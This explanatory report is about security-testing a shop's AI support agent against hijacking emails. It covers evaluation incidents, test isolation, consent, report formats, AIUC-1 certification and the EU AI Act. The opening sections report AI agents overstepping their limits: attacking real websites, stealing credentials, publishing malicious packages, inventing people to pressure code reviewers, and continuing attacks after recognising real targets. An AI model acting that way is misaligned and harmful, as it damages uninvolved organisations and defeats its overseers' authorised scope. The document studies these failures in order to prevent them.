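Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In the most serious incident, a fictional target had the same name as a real website. When Claude couldn't reach the simulated target, it attacked the real website, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

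In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Citing an unnamed source, Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model also changed the company's internal systems. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it recognised the companies were real.

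Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one test scenario, but Anthropic writes that its three incidents involved three different ones. Either way, choosing a better company name would not have been enough, because the internet connection would still have been open.

AISI had deliberately left the connection open so that the agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

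One agent also left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a public code-hosting service, and later agents found and used them. Leftovers from one run can therefore affect the next run's result as well as cause harm. AISI worked with GitHub to remove the accounts and instructions.

### Isolating any agent test

The shop's test may include a second model that plays the attacker, as VERA and GPT-Red do. Because this model is told to attack, it is much more likely to attack strangers than a support agent that answers complaints, so it should be able to send messages only to the support agent's test address. For attacks on the live agent, a prepared email is safer than a model that invents attacks as it goes.

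The barrier must also be outside the model. Anthropic's prompt incorrectly stated that Claude had no internet access, which led Claude to treat real systems as part of the simulation. Before each run, the shop should try to reach an outside address from the test machine and confirm that the attempt fails. If the test needs some outside connections, the shop can allow only those. Irregular also recommends rechecking invented names before every run, since somebody can register a matching website after the designers choose them.

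Telling the agent what is off limits takes little effort and may help. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists the lack of explicit rules for internet use as a possible contributing factor. However, such an instruction doesn't replace blocking the connection. Anthropic's older model, Opus 4.7, continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

Somebody also has to monitor the test while it runs. AISI's agents began acting outside their scope on 25 July, and general security monitoring flagged this on 28 July. Irregular says that hacking tests are hard to monitor because the permitted actions also look like attacks. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Monitoring is easier for the shop, because its agent has four tools and any connection to an unknown address is suspicious.

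### Permission and personal data

The shop's management can authorise attacks on systems the shop controls, but not on those run by the payment company, the email host, the model vendor or the operator of an MCP server. It therefore has to check each provider's rules on security testing and ask where they are unclear. One $12 refund request may count as normal use, but a thousand attack emails may not. GitHub confirmed that some actions by AISI's agents had broken its terms of service.

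Whoever approves a test should have authority over every shop system it could affect, and should not be the tester. The approval should be in writing and state the systems, dates, limits, network access and who can stop the test. Misunderstandings about network access contributed to the Irregular incidents, and a source told Sabin that the AI developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The shop and any outside tester should therefore sign the same description of the setup.

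Customers haven't agreed to take part in an attack, so no real customer should be its target. Their data can still end up in a test through replays and shadow runs. OpenAI's chat study used only conversations from people who had let the company use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information first. Chawla and Koul's tool removes sensitive values before it stores a recording. The shop could give each real name and address its own invented replacement and use it throughout a run, so the agent can still match a complaint to an order. Automatic replacement may miss details in free text, such as a remark about a neighbour's illness, so recordings also need restricted access and a deletion date.

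An outside tester may not be allowed to see the shop's real conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines public conversations as a substitute. In OpenAI's tests, predictions based on public data were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Public data is good enough for a rough comparison of models, but it doesn't contain the shop's refund policy or its customers' order histories.

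The plan should also say who informs outsiders if a test affects them. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and was still trying to reach one of them on 30 July. Google contacted the companies its model had entered, but ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. That overstates how well the checks worked, because the model stopped only after it had broken in.

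## What do standards, certificates and laws accept as evidence?

The shop knows which attacks it has and hasn't tried on its agent, but an outsider doesn't. Suppose the shop's payment company wants evidence about the agent before it agrees to process the agent's refunds. It couldn't tell from the words "passed security testing" whether the tests covered the agent now in use, or how hard anyone had tried to break it.

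### A report that an outsider can use

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents, submitted its *Response to Consultation* in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that had asked for comments on the use of AI in finance. The response recommends that a test record include the agent's exact configuration, the limits within which it may work, the version of the test criteria, the date and scope of testing, unresolved findings, the person responsible and the changes that require a new assessment. A security test also needs an account of what the attacker could do.

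For the support agent, a short report could look like this. The details are invented.

| Item | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment | The support agent as configured on 1 October 2026: exact model version and settings, the company serving the model, hashes of the instructions, tools and payment rules, and a copy of the memory |
| Approved use | Answers complaints and refunds up to $100 to the original card |
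| Test set | Hijacking emails, version 3: 300 different emails, none used while developing the agent |
| Runs | One per email, with no technical errors. Code checked the tool calls and the payment ledger |
| Attacker's powers | Knows the refund policy and sends one email per run, but can't read the reply or revise the attack |
| Results | Four attempted unauthorised refunds (95% upper bound: 3%), none paid (upper bound: 1%). The agent resolved 90 of 100 ordinary complaints |
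| Not tested | Attachments, notes planted in earlier conversations, attackers who revise their emails |
| Tester | An outside firm that the shop chose and paid. The firm wrote the emails |
| Open finding | The model still obeys some hostile emails. The support manager is responsible |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026, or as soon as the model, instructions, tools, permissions or rules change |

The payment company can use this report even though the agent failed four times. The report shows that the model is unreliable and that the payment rules contained the damage. It also shows that nobody tried an adaptive attack, so the company can ask for one.

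An expiry date is useful because attackers find new methods even when a deployment stays the same, and a report without one could circulate for years. The exact date, such as 31 December, is partly arbitrary because nothing happens to the agent that day.

The payment company may also want to check some of the runs itself. AIUC recommends giving auditors records of inputs, tool calls, permissions and results, and treating the model's account of its reasoning as unverified. A model's displayed reasoning may not match the steps it took, so its claim that it "checked the policy" is weaker evidence than a logged call to the policy page.

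### What governments have published

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models and agents with benchmarks. The guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, but it doesn't appear to have published a final version. The guide is voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that benchmark evaluations can't meet every objective.

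A second document, *Best Practice*, from July 2026, advises outside evaluators on automated tests of language models. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. *Best Practice* excludes red-team tests and tests of agents, and the shop's hijacking test is both. It also does not cover how to build a new test or interpret results.

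Much of the network's advice on record-keeping still applies to the shop. Evaluators should keep full logs and record the model version, the settings and whether safeguards were on. They should also record who served the model, because the same model may have materially different capabilities when run by different providers. If an LLM judge decides the results, evaluators should compare a representative sample of its verdicts with human ones. The network notes that many of its practices also suit agents, and refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other work for the additional problems agents raise.

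In August, NIST published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which presents a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. It covers agents as well as other AI systems. The comment period closed on 6 October. The method could help the shop plan its tests, but the shop would still have to decide how many unauthorised refunds to tolerate.

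NIST is also developing standards for agents through its AI Agent Standards Initiative, and control overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. In August 2025 it proposed separate overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents. An overlay could give an assessor a list of controls to look for, such as restricted credentials, but it wouldn't show how often the agent obeys instructions in a hostile email.

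Other official documents concern whether an organisation has to test at all. According to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 requires security testing before an AI system's release and expects the operator to test again before deployment. HackerOne sells security testing, so it has an interest in such requirements. The Australian Government's *Statement 28* requires agencies to test safety measures with harmful or incorrect inputs but only recommends adversarial testing, so an agency could comply without anyone seriously trying to attack its AI agent.

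### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a private standard for certifying particular agents, launched in 2025. The July 2026 edition has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Most call for policies, safeguards or records. Six call for testing by third parties, at least every three months:

- resistance to adversarial attacks, including prompt injection
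- harmful outputs
- outputs outside the agent's intended subject
- further risks defined for the particular agent
- invented information
- unauthorised tool calls

In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC gives the example of an unauthorised refund. The company being certified shows how it restricts the agent's tools, what limits apply to transactions and what the agent's tool-call records contain. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. This combination is good because the configuration shows which rules exist and the test can show whether they work.

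It might still have missed the shop's original mistake. The $100 cap was a real transaction limit, and the refund theft stayed below it. The tester would have found the problem only by trying a small refund to a stranger's account.

None of the 51 requirements sets a maximum attack success rate. AIUC leaves the institution using the agent to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is reasonable, since a wrong refund and a leaked medical record call for different limits. But it means two certified agents can have very different failure rates, and a buyer can't learn either rate from the certificate.

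Quarterly testing also leaves gaps, because the shop's vendor could replace the model the day after a test, when the next scheduled outside test may be three months away. AIUC recommends reassessing the affected parts of a deployment after any material change, and AIUC-1 requires internal tests before changes that need formal approval. But the shop can't test an update beforehand if the vendor doesn't announce it.

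### Who stands behind the certificate

Outside auditors examine the controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman (2026), an accounting firm that specialises in security audits, announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor. The firm lists Orrick (a law firm), the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE as partners in developing the standard.

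The standard has gained support quickly. Schellman counted more than 60 security leaders in AIUC's consortium, and KPMG gave a figure of more than 250 in a later announcement. KPMG was the first Big Four accounting firm to obtain AIUC-1 certification for one of its own AI capabilities. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC's founders came from Anthropic, McKinsey, the Center for AI Safety and METR, and that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann was an early investor. In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports the partners' claim that the certification is the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk.

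AIUC has several roles that would ideally belong to different organisations. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The company seeking certification also picks its auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be easy to work with. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

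AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. But AIUC has less to lose from a lenient test if other companies pay most of the claims. When the voice software company ElevenLabs obtained cover in February, AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) credited the policy to "leading insurers".

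AIUC discloses its commercial interest. It also warns that many institutions may be wrong in the same way if they all rely on a few assurance providers or test methods.

### Does certification by automated test make agents more secure?

The case for certification is that shared requirements and regular outside tests make vendors' claims easier to compare. Vendors that might otherwise have tested nothing also have to produce evidence. Without a common standard, every buyer sends every vendor a different questionnaire, and vendors choose which test results to publish.

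Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab and contributed to a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, argues that specific technical controls do more than broad policies. He compares them to multi-factor authentication, which he says reduced break-ins in a way that policy commitments didn't. But he acknowledged to Help Net Security that no large long-term study has compared incident rates between organisations that use technically specific frameworks and those that rely on broader governance. Koyejo also co-founded Virtue AI, which sells agent testing.

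He reports that early adopters get through procurement faster and have less trouble with audits. Vendors would get the same benefits even if the certificate had no effect on security, as long as buyers trusted it.

AIUC-1 certificates are also hard to compare. Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. A vendor could certify a support agent that only answers questions, also sell a version that issues refunds, and show the same badge beside both on its website. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

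The main objection to certificates is that vendors can pass the test by tuning their agents to the attacks they expect. The International Network warns of a further bias, that evaluators who automate their grading may drift towards whatever a machine can score easily. For an agent, that favours checking for a forbidden tool call over checking whether a reply misled the customer.

Some requirements may not involve a test. Zeltser notes that documentation alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society areas. Under the requirement on misuse for cyberattacks, for example, a company must "implement or document" guardrails.

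Marketing can present a test as a guarantee. The announcement about ElevenLabs says that certification involved more than 5,000 adversarial simulations and that the testing "proved the robustness" of the product. Even if all 5,000 had been independent attacks and none had succeeded, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 0.06%, and only for attacks like those in the test. The simulations covered six areas, so only some of them tested security. AIUC was more careful in July, when it wrote that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety.

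Hidden test data makes it harder to prepare for a particular test. NIST has started a voluntary programme, AITE, that evaluates models on data their developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST cautioned against reading too much into early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks. The programme tests models, so the shop would still need to test its own refund tool. A certifier could likewise write new attacks every quarter and keep some of them secret.

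Researchers could also study the question without waiting years for incident data, by giving the same independent attackers the same number of attempts against certified and uncertified agents with similar tools and permissions. If the certified agents resisted only attacks like those in the certification test, that would support the critics. If they also resisted new ones, the certificate would be worth more, although companies that seek certification may already have been more careful.

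For now, an AIUC-1 certificate is useful evidence that somebody outside the company has examined an agent's controls and tested the agent by attacking it. The payment company should still ask for a report like the one above.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. That description fits agent hijacking, although the article doesn't name prompt injection. It also doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a required number of test runs.

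Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. A company that measures a 1% failure rate can't tell from Article 15 whether that rate is appropriate.

Under Article 72, the provider of a system, meaning the company that develops it or markets it under its own name, must have a plan for monitoring it after sale. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. A test report from before release can't satisfy this duty alone. Under Article 26, the duties of a company that deploys somebody else's high-risk system include following the provider's instructions, monitoring the system and keeping its logs for at least six months.

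These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

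The shop's support agent probably isn't a high-risk system, since handling complaints about parcels is not on the Act's list. If the shop used the same agent to sort applications for a warehouse position, the shop would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, even with the model and software unchanged. The classification here depends on how the agent is used, much as a security test depends on how the agent is deployed.

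For most systems on the list, the provider assesses its own compliance without needing outside approval. The law requires technical documentation that includes the test procedures, the measures used, the test logs, and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A certificate under an official EU cybersecurity scheme can create a presumption that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements the certificate covers. AIUC-1 is a private standard and does not create this presumption.

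### Audit laws for frontier developers

Some laws, such as the audit law Illinois SB 315, apply to the companies that train the most capable models, not to the businesses that build agents with them. The shop may learn something from such an audit about how its model vendor manages risk. But the audit doesn't cover the shop's instructions, database permissions or payment rules, so the shop can't present it as evidence about the support agent.

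AIUC makes the same distinction for voluntary certificates. It writes that a provider's certificates and reports on its models can inform a buyer, but don't show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.
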